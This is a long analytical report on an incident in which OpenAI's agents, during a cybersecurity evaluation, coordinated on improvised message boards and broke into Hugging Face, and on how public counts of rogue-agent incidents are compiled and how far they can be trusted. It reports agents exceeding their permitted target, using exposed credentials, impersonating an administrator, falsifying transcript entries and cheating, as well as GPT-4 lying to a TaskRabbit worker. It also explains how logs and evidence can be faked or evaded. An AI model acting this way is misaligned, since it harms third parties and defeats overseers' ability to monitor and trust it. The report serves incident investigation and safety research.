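Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700), because agents that could finish their work mostly had no reason to look for help.

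Training had also encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI found that one of the training runs that produced the main model had reinforced increasingly complex forms of cheating. It thinks the unauthorised messaging began as an extension of training in which agents were allowed to work together. The test offered no reward for attacking Hugging Face, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. Most of the agents already had the right answer and could have submitted it, but they had read the benchmark's published description and wrongly expected a stricter check.

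OpenAI later ran something close to the counterfactual test. It measured how often a model would break into infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. Leaving those out was therefore a major cause of the incident. The size of the effect is less certain for the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident and may have tested a different model.

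### Did the agents just do what a hacking test asked?

Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that OpenAI says it prompted the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". This explains why the agents were looking for security flaws, and a sceptic could say that they hacked because OpenAI told them to. But the prompt does not explain why they chose Hugging Face, since the instructions that METR describes confined them to a different target.

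Agents had also behaved similarly when nobody had asked them to hack anything. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an agent that was working on a spreadsheet in training on 8 May. It needed online files that it could not open, so it tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database left a note asking other agents for the file. The next day, another agent looked for the same file on Hugging Face, using a login key that one of the site's users had exposed.

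These examples suggest that tasks the agents could not complete mattered more than the hacking prompt. The examples come mainly from OpenAI's own account, because METR's scope did not include May. But several OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May.

### The claim that OpenAI staged it

A social media user called Coffee Indiana told Platformer that the story was "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* dismisses this as ridiculous, pointing out that OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days that they had hacked a partner, and ended up in a matter involving law enforcement. This is a good answer to some versions of the claim, but not all.

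One version of the claim is that the two companies invented the breach. Hugging Face would have had to make a false report to the authorities and damage its own reputation for security. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but that remark deserves less weight than the original disclosure because the companies were by then presenting themselves as partners. A third company, JFrog, would also have had to join the hoax, since, according to Willison (2026), it confirmed flaws in its software that the agents had exploited and credited OpenAI with reporting them.

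Another possibility is that somebody at OpenAI secretly ordered a real attack. The transcripts are evidence against this because they show the idea developing among the agents over several days. Forged transcripts would have had to be consistent with tens of thousands of messages and with Hugging Face's account of the attack. Removing a single order would have been easier, but the forger would also have had to remove every later reference to it. Hugging Face's surprise doesn't count against a secret order, since it would have been surprised either way.

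OpenAI's staff also had a legal reason not to stage the incident. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow that hacking a website is a crime when done knowingly. A deliberate stunt would therefore have exposed them to prosecution, whereas an accident might not have.

The disruption to OpenAI is weaker evidence against staging. The company paused some of its training after the incident, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. But a stunt can go wrong, so the disruption is little guide to what anyone intended.

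### Critics who accept that the breach was real

Several experts accused OpenAI of exploiting the incident for publicity, but they did not claim that it had staged the attack. Hutchins called its statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". His main complaint was that OpenAI had tested dangerous models with reduced guardrails, poor isolation and too little monitoring. OpenAI's August reports largely support this complaint. Its systems for monitoring agents' reasoning were not running on this evaluation, and OpenAI estimates that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

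Heather Ceylan, chief information security officer at the software company Box, found the story suspiciously flattering to both companies. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher in Bavaria, objected that describing a model as "going rogue" shifts blame from the people who ran the experiment to the model. His criticism of the wording is fair and compatible with METR's findings. OpenAI can be responsible for an attack that none of its staff ordered, just as Sage was responsible for the e-mail to Rob Pike.

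Timnit Gebru, who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, also called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". But Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that her complaint was that OpenAI had made the matter seem less serious than it was, which is close to the opposite of saying the company invented a threat.

Nathan Hamiel, a research director at the security company Kudelski, wrote on 23 July in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* (2026) that "I'm not claiming this was a stunt". But he argued that OpenAI's financial troubles gave it a reason to want attention, and that its lack of detail invited suspicion. His doubts were reasonable at that point. The next day, Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported similar complaints from within the industry. Hugging Face published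 a long technical account on 28 July, when OpenAI had offered only seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

The August reports answered most of Hamiel's questions about the test environment and how the attack developed. They did not answer his question about cost, and he had expected never to find out. OpenAI removed the size of the agents' computing budgets from METR's report. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can judge how much a similar attack would cost others.

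### Doubts that remain

Martin Alderson asked in a post whether the attack was "a very bad marketing stunt". Discussing that post, Willison (2026) found it puzzling that OpenAI had not noticed what its agents were doing. It later emerged that some staff had noticed earlier signs. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, an alert led on-call staff to another ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, and the staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which erased the messages, and restarted its evaluations on 7 July.

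People had seen agents break out of their isolation and had let the testing continue, but that does not amount to approving the attack on Hugging Face, which began later. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its importance. That is plausible in a large company, but METR did not examine who knew what. Nothing published suggests that anyone let the agents run hoping for a spectacle, though METR's investigation was not designed to find out.

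METR also could not explain why a large share of the agents on the board, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. It suspects an outside process ended their runs. An automatic limit would be one ordinary explanation. If a person stopped them, somebody at OpenAI intervened a week before the alert that the company says led it to uncover the attack.

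Another gap is the main model's training, where both METR's scope and OpenAI's redactions limit what outsiders can learn. OpenAI has said that training reinforced cheating, but outsiders cannot check how strongly, or whether staff saw it happening at the time. On the day the reports came out, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still had not disclosed everything.

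### A case from the UK AI Security Institute

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that agents had also acted without authorisation in one of its own cybersecurity evaluations. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and according to Stratfor's *Cyber* (2026), they tried to deceive real people in outside organisations. The institute has no model to sell, so the marketing explanation fits this case poorly. However, the institute was reporting on its own test, which again involved hacking. The case makes it less likely that such behaviour is limited to OpenAI or was invented by its publicity department, but it gives little evidence of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use.

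## Counting rogue behaviour from posts and news reports

Several groups collect and count reported cases to find out how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Once an episode is counted, a mistake about it becomes harder to correct, because journalists and officials quote the total without the details of each case. One widely quoted total comes from *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. The study counted 698 incidents in posts on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and found that the monthly number had risen 4.9-fold.

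They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, which are goals that an AI system's developers or users don't intend. Their count is broader, covering "scheming-related" behaviour that has to meet only one half of this definition, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction is counted.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The study worked in four stages.

1. A search of X collected 3,391,950 posts that named an AI system, contained a word suggesting misconduct or alarm, and had an image or a link to a shared chat.
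2. A cheap language model discarded the posts that clearly had nothing to do with scheming. Its instructions were to keep anything borderline, and 183,420 posts remained.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. Posts about real use that scored at least 5 went through, and there were 895 of them.
4. The team merged reports of the same event, which left 698 incidents.

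The 183,420 "transcripts" in the study's abstract are posts that passed the first filter, and only about one in 200 reached a score of 5.

The study correctly merged 112 posts about the most famous case, an OpenClaw agent deleting a user's e-mails, into one incident. But it counted five posts about the agent of Replit, a coding service, as five incidents, although by its own descriptions one was a round-up and two repeated earlier reports. One of these posts describes the deletion of a database with records of more than 1,200 executives, which seems to be the event that Fortune covered in July 2025, three months before the study period began. The study therefore dates an incident by when somebody posted about it, which can be long after it happened. Correcting the Replit count would lower the total by only a few.

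### What a score of 5 lets in

| Score | What the post shows | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Nothing relevant, a joke, an advertisement, an ordinary error or misuse by the user | Not counted |
| 2 | A claim without evidence | Not counted |
| 3–4 | Some evidence, but innocent explanations remain plausible | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence that is partial, concerns something minor or raises some doubts about credibility | 516 |
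| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of limited misbehaviour | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of something serious | 0 |

Nearly three-quarters of the incidents received the lowest qualifying score. A cut-off of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a cut-off of 7 would have left 30. The only incident to score 8 was MJ Rathbun's attack, which counts as one full incident even though Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own.

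The scoring instructions address staging by giving a 0 to jokes, scams and promotional posts. They also give a 0 to behaviour that the user deliberately engineered, for instance with a jailbreak (a prompt meant to defeat a model's safety training), unless the AI went beyond what the prompt set up. Long role-play about sentience or "breaking free" does not count as credible evidence, and the scoring model should treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors.

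These rules can catch only staging that is visible in the post. The scoring model is not given the persona file, the operator's earlier messages or the attempts the user threw away. In the invented case of Dana and Quill, Dana's screenshot would get the same score whether or not Dana had ordered the post. The model also has no tool for detecting edited images, which the team lists as future work. It judges whether a transcript is plausible, and a competent forger will produce a plausible one.

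The team tested the scoring on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the experts' consensus, while the experts scored 0.70 against each other. The model therefore appears to score posts much as an expert would. But the experts saw the same screenshots as the model, so the test doesn't measure how many of the posts were true.

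Some of the published examples involve a lot of prompting. In one, Gemini's reasoning includes manipulating the user's impressions, but the user appears to have asked it to adopt a mocking tone. In another, an agent "admitted" to a "control bias" after its user confronted it about a design recommendation. Models readily agree with accusations, so the confession may owe more to the question than to anything the agent did earlier. A third agent controlled the treasury of a crypto token and lost about $270,000 worth of the token when a stranger manipulated it into a transfer. The stranger had asked for only 4 SOL, a small sum in another cryptocurrency.

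This objection applies less to the cases of deleted files and databases, because a mistake by the agent would explain them better than hidden prompting. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that mistakes may account for many of the most harmful cases.

The search terms included "moltbook", and the study neither excludes the site nor counts it separately. Some of the 698 incidents may therefore be screenshots of Moltbook posts. The rules on role-play and promotion would have removed many of the manifestos and messaging-app posts, provided the scoring model recognised them as role-play or promotion. The site's first surge of attention probably had little effect on the 4.9-fold figure, because it came before 9 February, the start of the later of the two months compared.

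### Genuine links and hidden instructions

The study treats public share links as especially reliable because "they cannot be doctored or faked". Such a link opens a copy of a chat on the chatbot company's own website, where the user can't retype the model's reply. This makes forging one much harder than editing a screenshot.

A user can still stage a genuine conversation. Many chatbots accept standing instructions or saved memories, which the model reads before the chat begins. If the shared page leaves these out, readers won't see an instruction to behave secretively. A user can also ask the same question repeatedly and share only the most alarming chat. A reply that appears in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in twenty attempts. Or the user can spend the first part of the chat building a scene in which the model is about to be replaced by a rival, then quote only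 the last answer on X. The shared link would include that setup, but readers would have to open it and read from the beginning to see it.

Share links are also poorly suited to documenting what agents do, because they record chats. When an agent deletes files or changes its own permissions, the evidence is usually in a terminal window or a coding program, which people share as screenshots. The scoring model recorded what kind of evidence each post contained, but the study does not report the totals, so readers can't tell how many of the 698 incidents are based on share links.

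### The fivefold rise

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. A surge of interest in misbehaving AI could cause such a rise even if the AI systems hadn't changed, so the team measured how much the discussion had grown. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. If incidents had also grown 1.7-fold, the last month would have had about 110. In a statistical model that allows for the volume of such posts, the growth in incidents falls from about 47% a month to about 27%, so growing interest may explain part of the rise but probably not all.

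This comparison does not correct for staging, because staged posts may grow at a different pace from other posts. People who want attention can copy whatever did well last month. If they learn to produce screenshots that look like clear evidence, their posts will join the small group that scores 5 or more. The total number of posts that pass the first filter would hardly change, because more than 99% of them never reach that group.

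Still, staging alone is unlikely to explain the whole excess. Suppose 10 of the 65 incidents in the first month were staged and the other 55 grew 1.7-fold, to about 94. The remaining 225 incidents in the last month would then all have to be staged, a more than 22-fold increase from 10. It is much more plausible that staging explains part of the excess, and the published figures can't rule that out.

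The spread of agents is probably a bigger cause. OpenClaw and several more capable coding models came out during the study period. If five times as many agents were running in March as in October, a fivefold rise in incidents would mean that the average agent misbehaved about as often as before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many agents were running and that reporting habits may also have changed.

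They defend the use of unverified reports by comparing them to those in the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report side effects of medicines. Regulators can't confirm every report but still learn from clusters. The comparison is only partly fair, because people who post on X can gain followers, customers or buyers for a token, an incentive that patients filling in a Yellow Card don't have.

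Researchers could estimate how many of the 698 incidents were genuine by drawing 50 at random and asking the people who posted them for complete logs. If 40 proved genuine, the share among all 698 would probably lie between about 67% and 89%, or roughly 470 to 620 incidents. Repeating the check separately on the first and last months would show whether staging had become more common.

### How a count becomes an incident

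Retellings soon dropped the word "related". Slashdot's *Number of AI Chatbots Ignoring Human Instructions Increasing, Study Says* quotes the Guardian as reporting "nearly 700 real-world cases of AI scheming".

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automatic monitor that collects and classifies news about AI. Its entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) records press coverage of the study as a separate AI incident. The page lists 15 articles, each with an AI-generated explanation of its classification. Although all 15 articles were about the same study, 14 of the explanations classify the matter as an incident with actual harm, and one classifies it as a hazard on the grounds that nobody had reported direct harm. Anyone who adds up the monitor's entries would therefore count a research paper as a case of AI misbehaviour.

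The think tank now runs a Loss of Control Observatory, which relies on user reports from X. It logged more than 300 cases in July, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). In August, the OECD listed this count as another incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), this time with an AI-generated reference to "injury to persons via cyberattacks". The Hugging Face break-in also became public in July, which may have made people more willing to report their own agents.

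The observatory's name adds to the confusion. According to Eastern Eye, the observatory applies the term to any case where there are clear signs that an AI system was scheming or doing something similar. *Scheming in the wild* had used "loss of control" for a far worse situation, in which people could regain control of an AI system only at extreme cost or not at all. Most of the incidents in that study were minor or easy to reverse.

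### METR's 44 cases

METR, the non-profit that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, has collected 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their user's intention. The collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes no cases from social media.

| Where the case came from | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards (safety reports that accompany new models) | 21 |
| METR's own tests of companies' models | 18 |
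| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that told METR privately and anonymously | 2 |

An AI agent searched public documents for cases, and METR kept those with enough detail. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which removes one obvious form of staging. People set the tasks, but the agents were supposed to complete them honestly.

METR scores every case on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its permitted scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources that were off limits. Deception is what it did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task, and in the highest it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude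 Opus 4.7 then ranks the cases within each tier, judging overreach by how hard the same feat would be for a human and deception by how hard the act would be to discover. Separate scales are better than a single score because an agent that openly exceeds its permissions and one that lies about a small failure call for different precautions.

In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or appear to. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

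A case on this list usually has better evidence behind it than a screenshot on X, because METR or the company that reported it could examine the agent's run. The list is therefore more convincing about what agents can do, but it doesn't show how often they misbehave. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only the 18 that seemed most interesting. Nearly half of the list comes from Anthropic's system cards, which may have more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how its models compare with others.

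### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, draws heavily on news reports, so it has the same gaps they do. In March 2023 it added an entry about OpenAI's GPT-4, titled *GPT-4 Reportedly Posed as Blind Person to Convince Human to Complete CAPTCHA*. The human was a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and a CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The Independent's *‘No, I’m not a robot’* presented the episode as GPT-4 tricking a human into helping it.

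The evaluators' own transcript, in Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, gives people a much larger part.

| Step | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Hiring a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid CAPTCHA-solving service | The researchers' prompt |
| A TaskRabbit log-in, the fake name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 | The researchers |
| Clicking, typing and taking screenshots | A researcher, following the model's commands |
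| The job description | The model |
| Asking the same worker to solve a CAPTCHA at log-in | A researcher's hint |
| The claim to have a vision impairment | The model |

When the CAPTCHA blocked its log-in, GPT-4 planned to pass the puzzle to another copy of itself. A researcher replaced that reasoning with a line pointing out that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one puzzle, a second appeared, and the worker asked whether "Mary" was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, which it did. Nobody had told it to lie, so that part of the famous story is true. The lie achieved nothing, though, because the second CAPTCHA expired before the model submitted the answer.

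Futurism made the opposite mistake. It reported that GPT-4 "was prompted" not to reveal that it was a robot, but the model had generated the sentence about not revealing this itself. The transcript shows the researcher's replacement line in red and the model's text in black. A plain-text copy loses the colours, so the researcher's idea looks like GPT-4's.

The database entry does not mention the researchers' help. Software has labelled the event as intentional fraud or manipulation by an AI, and as occurring before the model's release. An older copy of the entry in the AI Incident Database labels it "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" and places it after release. That older label was a poor fit because the researchers had set the goal.

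The word "Reportedly" in the title is a poor warning of such gaps because the database uses it very widely. The front page of the AI Incident Database has an entry saying that a former police officer "Reportedly" misused a licence-plate system, above a link to a report of the officer's guilty plea. In the database's *AI agent systems*, an espionage case that Anthropic investigated is described with "reportedly", "purported" and "allegedly". These words let the editors avoid stating an accusation as fact, but they don't help a reader tell a doubtful case from a well-documented one. The "Allegedly" in the title of the MJ Rathbun entry is therefore little guide to the strength of that case.

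Writers can be more specific about which facts are missing. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection of reports on agents' activity online, summarises one case with "Model and operator unknown" and another with "no successful bypass established".

### Cases that never reach a list

All these counts also miss real incidents, probably a great many. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that professional developers often can't share transcripts for confidentiality reasons, that less technical users may not notice anything odd, and that many people never post on X. People also tend to post about dramatic behaviour, and are unlikely to post about an agent that quietly invents a figure in a spreadsheet.

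Companies know of cases that the public could not have posted about. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months, all involving systems still under development. In *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, Wheatley (2026) reported that agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes. Ten days later, in *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. Investigators may dismiss many of these, and the figure can't be compared directly with the 698 because the two counts may define an incident differently. Even a single attack is hard to count consistently. Most lists would count the Hugging Face break-in as one entry, although about 700 agents took part.

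Disclosure can also come late. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and in May some of them imitated an administrator by replacing a letter in the username with a Cyrillic lookalike. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before the public did.

The hardest cases to count are those that agents successfully concealed. None of METR's 44 cases involved an agent that effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from its logs, and METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list. METR accepts that companies may have missed or not reported worse cases.

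Missing cases and staged ones do not cancel out. A public count is roughly

(real incidents × chance that a real incident gets counted) + false entries.

The same total can come from numbers of real incidents that differ 50-fold, as two invented cases show. With 100,000 real incidents, a 0.6% chance of each being counted and 98 false entries, the total is 698. The total is also 698 with 2,000 real incidents, a 15% chance of each being counted and 398 false entries, which make up more than half of it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest checking public reports against developers' internal monitoring data, which could supply the number of incidents and the number of runs.

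## What the cases show about telling agent initiative from staging

In a list of incidents, the Hugging Face break-in and an unchecked screenshot each get one entry, although the evidence behind them is very different. The table compares the main cases, and its verdicts cover only whether the agent chose the act.

| Case | Who wrote it | Who chose the act | Who set the goal | Who gained | Best evidence | Verdict and confidence |
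|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal endorses GOAT | The model | Ayrey asked and the model agreed | Ayrey, through training and set-up | Early buyers, the bot's wallet, probably Ayrey | Dated posts and Ayrey's own statements | Prompted; high |
| tee_hee_he's posts | The model, if OpenRouter was honest | A half-hourly timer | The team | Nobody known; there was no token | Attestation | No human posting, little initiative; high |
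| Thank-you e-mail to Rob Pike | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Sage | Nobody obvious | Public log and Pike's copy | Initiative within a broad goal; high |
| eudaemon_0's messaging campaign | Probably the model | Unknown | Unknown | The app's maker | Posting speed and the owner's link to the app | Open |
| Crustafarianism | Probably the model | Disputed | Unknown | rk, in attention | rk's word | Open |
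| KookCapitalLLC's manifesto | Probably the model | The user | The user | The user, in attention | The user's own screenshots | Staged; fairly high |
| void_watcher's fast replies | Very probably the model | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody known | Timestamps and the replies' content | Open |
| MJ Rathbun's attack | Very probably the model | Probably the agent | The operator | Perhaps holders of the RATHBUN coin | Activity record, persona file, operator's statement | Probably initiative; modest |
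| Hugging Face break-in | The agents | The agents, as a group | OpenAI, for a different target | OpenAI, according to some critics | About 1,300 transcripts and the victim's records | Initiative; high |
| GPT-4's lie to a TaskRabbit worker | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Researchers | Nobody | The evaluators' transcript | Initiative in the lie only; high |

The agents' own initiative is well established in the e-mail to Pike, the Hugging Face break-in and GPT-4's lie. In all three cases an organisation ran the agents, kept records and let outsiders read at least some of those records. The unresolved cases all involve agents that private owners ran on Moltbook. This pattern probably reflects who keeps records, so it is no reason to think that personal agents act on their own less often. As a result, most of what is known about agent initiative comes from tests and experiments.

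### What each kind of evidence rules out

This ranking runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it rules out, if genuine | How to fake it or get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Almost nothing | Edit the page in a browser before taking the picture |
| Live post | An invented post | Type it and send it with the agent's key |
| Timestamps for the whole account | A person typing everything by hand | Use a script, or give the agent one order among many automatic posts |
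| Persona file with its edit history | An operator who wrote the relevant line into the file | Rewrite the history, or give the order by chat instead |
| Full log with the operator's messages | A typed order during the logged period | Delete the order, or rehearse beforehand and publish the best run |
| Independent access to the records | Most selective publication and careless editing | Supply an incomplete set, or give the order aloud |
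| Rerunning the same set-up | An act that the set-up hardly ever produces without an order | Hand over altered files |

A rerun ranks last because it can expose private rehearsal, which even a complete and accurate log of the published run would not show. But it can't show what happened on a particular night, so an investigator also needs the original records.

*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) conjectures that public evidence can never settle whether an agent or its operator chose to make a particular post. For any post an agent made on its own, the operator could have privately told it to write on that topic, in that community's style, at about that time, and the public would see the same text, timing, votes and replies. The paper treats this as a structural limit that better detection tools won't remove.

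The argument is sound if the aim is certainty. But when two explanations could both account for a post, one may still make it more likely than the other does. eudaemon_0's posts about private messaging served its owner's interests more obviously than its posts about Islamic ideas did, so they are stronger evidence of staging. Zerhoudi and colleagues also concede that platforms could partly solve the problem by disclosing agents' system prompts, which suggests that the main obstacle is limited access to information.

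In these cases, timing is the one kind of public evidence that can help tell an agent's initiative from staging. If an agent reacts to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, the reaction is more likely to be the agent's own. A slow reaction doesn't show whether a person prompted it, and even a fast one may follow a standing instruction, as void_watcher's replies could have.

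In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) rate twelve kinds of observable trace that might reveal an AI system outside human control. Activity at an inhuman pace, such as commits over several days or posts less than a millisecond apart, gets the lowest rating because it is "easily mimicked". Transcripts reported by users get the highest, although they often reach the public as screenshots.

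The two rankings disagree because they serve different purposes. Bollinger and colleagues want leads, and a false lead does little harm if somebody checks it. But a transcript used to prove that nobody ordered an act is only as trustworthy as the user who supplied it. Bollinger and colleagues also had no confirmed cases to test their ratings on when they published on 23 June, less than three weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

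Even if MJ Rathbun's operator had supplied the persona file's edit history, they could have altered it first if the only copy was on their own computer. A copy that an outside service stored before the attack would be much harder to fake.

Logs also need protection from the agent, since METR found false entries in the OpenAI agents' transcripts. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should treat the tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because the systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

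### What fingerprinting can and cannot detect

Websites can often tell which software is visiting them. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built nine test sites with various defences against bots and sent six web agents to them, including OpenClaw and ChatGPT Agent. For comparison, they sent older automation tools and visited the sites themselves. They recorded three layers of information about each visit and trained a classifier to identify the tool that made it.

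| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TLS, the opening exchange of an encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| Network address | 59.6% |
| Network address and TLS | 80.6% |
| Browser details, such as screen size and permissions | 93.1% |
| All three layers | 99.3% |

Agents that ran in a company's cloud were the easiest to recognise. Those on a user's computer were harder to recognise because they share the user's internet connection and often the same browser. "Stealth" modes frequently made an agent more conspicuous by creating odd combinations of settings. OpenClaw got past every defence on the test sites, including CAPTCHAs, so passing such defences is no longer good evidence that a visitor is human.

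The near-perfect score may not carry over to the open web. All the human visits came from two Linux machines running Chrome or Firefox, and Fayolle and colleagues warn that other equipment may give different results. Agents on Moltbook post by sending commands instead of filling in a web page, so the browser layer, which was the most informative, would usually be missing.

Fingerprinting also identifies the tool without showing who decided to use it. The researchers prompted every agent visit in the study, so a perfect classifier would label all of those visits "agent" even though none showed initiative. In the invented case of Dana and Quill, it might detect a post that Dana typed and sent from an ordinary browser. It could not distinguish a post that Dana ordered from one that Quill chose to send, because both would come from the same program on the same computer.

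Other fingerprints have the same limit. In *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) distinguished seven browsing agents from people by their typing, scrolling and mouse movements, while a detector from the web security company Cloudflare caught only one. *AgenTag* (2026) identifies coding agents mainly by how they describe their changes to a program. Copilot, for example, opens its work with a commit called "Initial plan". Claude Code was much easier to disguise and became barely identifiable without the labels it adds. In the Rathbun case, such methods could have tested Shambaugh's 5% possibility that no agent existed, but not his 20% possibility that the operator had directed or approved the attack.

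### The records that investigators need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what the companies that build and deploy agents should keep. Public incident databases usually lack the details that would explain why an agent did something. Ezell and colleagues want companies to retain:

- Everything the model received, including system prompts, users' messages, web pages and tool results
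- The model's reasoning, replies and actions
- The inputs and outputs of the software around the model
- Timestamps, with anonymised identifiers for users and sessions
- The model version and settings, including random seeds, so that investigators can attempt a rerun
- How the agent got access to each tool, what it did with it, and the tool's state before and afterwards

The users' messages and their timestamps matter most for detecting staging. A published report could include a redacted version of them, with the complete records available to investigators on request.

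Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that companies extend when an incident needs investigation or when agents do risky work. They cite as an example Anthropic's 2025 policy of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a detected breach of its rules. If a company with a 30-day limit ran the model behind Rathbun's attack of 11 February, its copy of the inputs and outputs would normally have expired around 13 March. The operator came forward on 17 February, which left more than three weeks to request it. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing, and no provider has a copy when an agent runs on a local model.

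The provider's log is especially valuable for a personal agent, because the operator, who keeps the other log, may be the one suspected of staging. The provider's log normally includes the persona file as it stood at the time and any recent order from the operator. The operator can later edit their own copies of both without changing what the provider received. If the operator typed a post by hand, the only sign in the provider's log would be the lack of matching output.

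The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that rerunning an episode requires at least the full message history and snapshots of the agent's files. If the agent used live websites, the post suggests having a language model simulate their replies, which makes a rerun possible but less faithful.

According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. Interviews are important because spoken orders aren't logged. All of this currently requires companies' consent. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, proposed that the law should compel access after serious incidents if companies won't give investigators the same independence as the NTSB, which investigates transport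 accidents in the US.

Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that logs contain private information, that storage costs money, and that no secure system exists for sharing such records between organisations. Keeping every hobbyist's conversations for years would be hard to justify just to settle arguments about viral posts. Keeping logs for a short period by default, with a quick way to freeze the records of a disputed case, would retain much less private information and need much less storage.

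### A worked example in odds

Investigators usually have to combine several imperfect pieces of evidence. In a hypothetical month, agents commit 20 dramatic acts on their own initiative and people stage another 100. People design staged acts to spread, so ten of them (10%) go viral, compared with one (5%) of the genuine acts.

Of the 120 acts, 20 were genuine and 100 were staged, so the odds that an act was genuine were 1 to 5. Staged acts are twice as likely to go viral, which halves the odds for a viral act to 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%.

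As with void_watcher's replies, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of initiative by how many times more likely that evidence is under initiative than under staging. Suppose the odds that a viral agent acted on its own initiative start at 1 to 10, a probability of 9%. Its operator then produces an edit history showing that the agent wrote the aggressive line in its own persona file. If such a history is five times as likely under initiative as under staging, the odds rise to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. The company that runs the model then supplies its own log, which contains no order. If that log is eight times as likely under initiative, and independent of the edit history, the odds rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

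This calculation assumes that the log comes from someone other than the operator. If the operator supplies both the history and the log, the log adds little, because a person who forged one probably forged the other.

| Viral cases remaining | Genuine | Staged | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 1,000 | 1 to 10 |
| With a favourable edit history | 50 | 100 | 1 to 2 |
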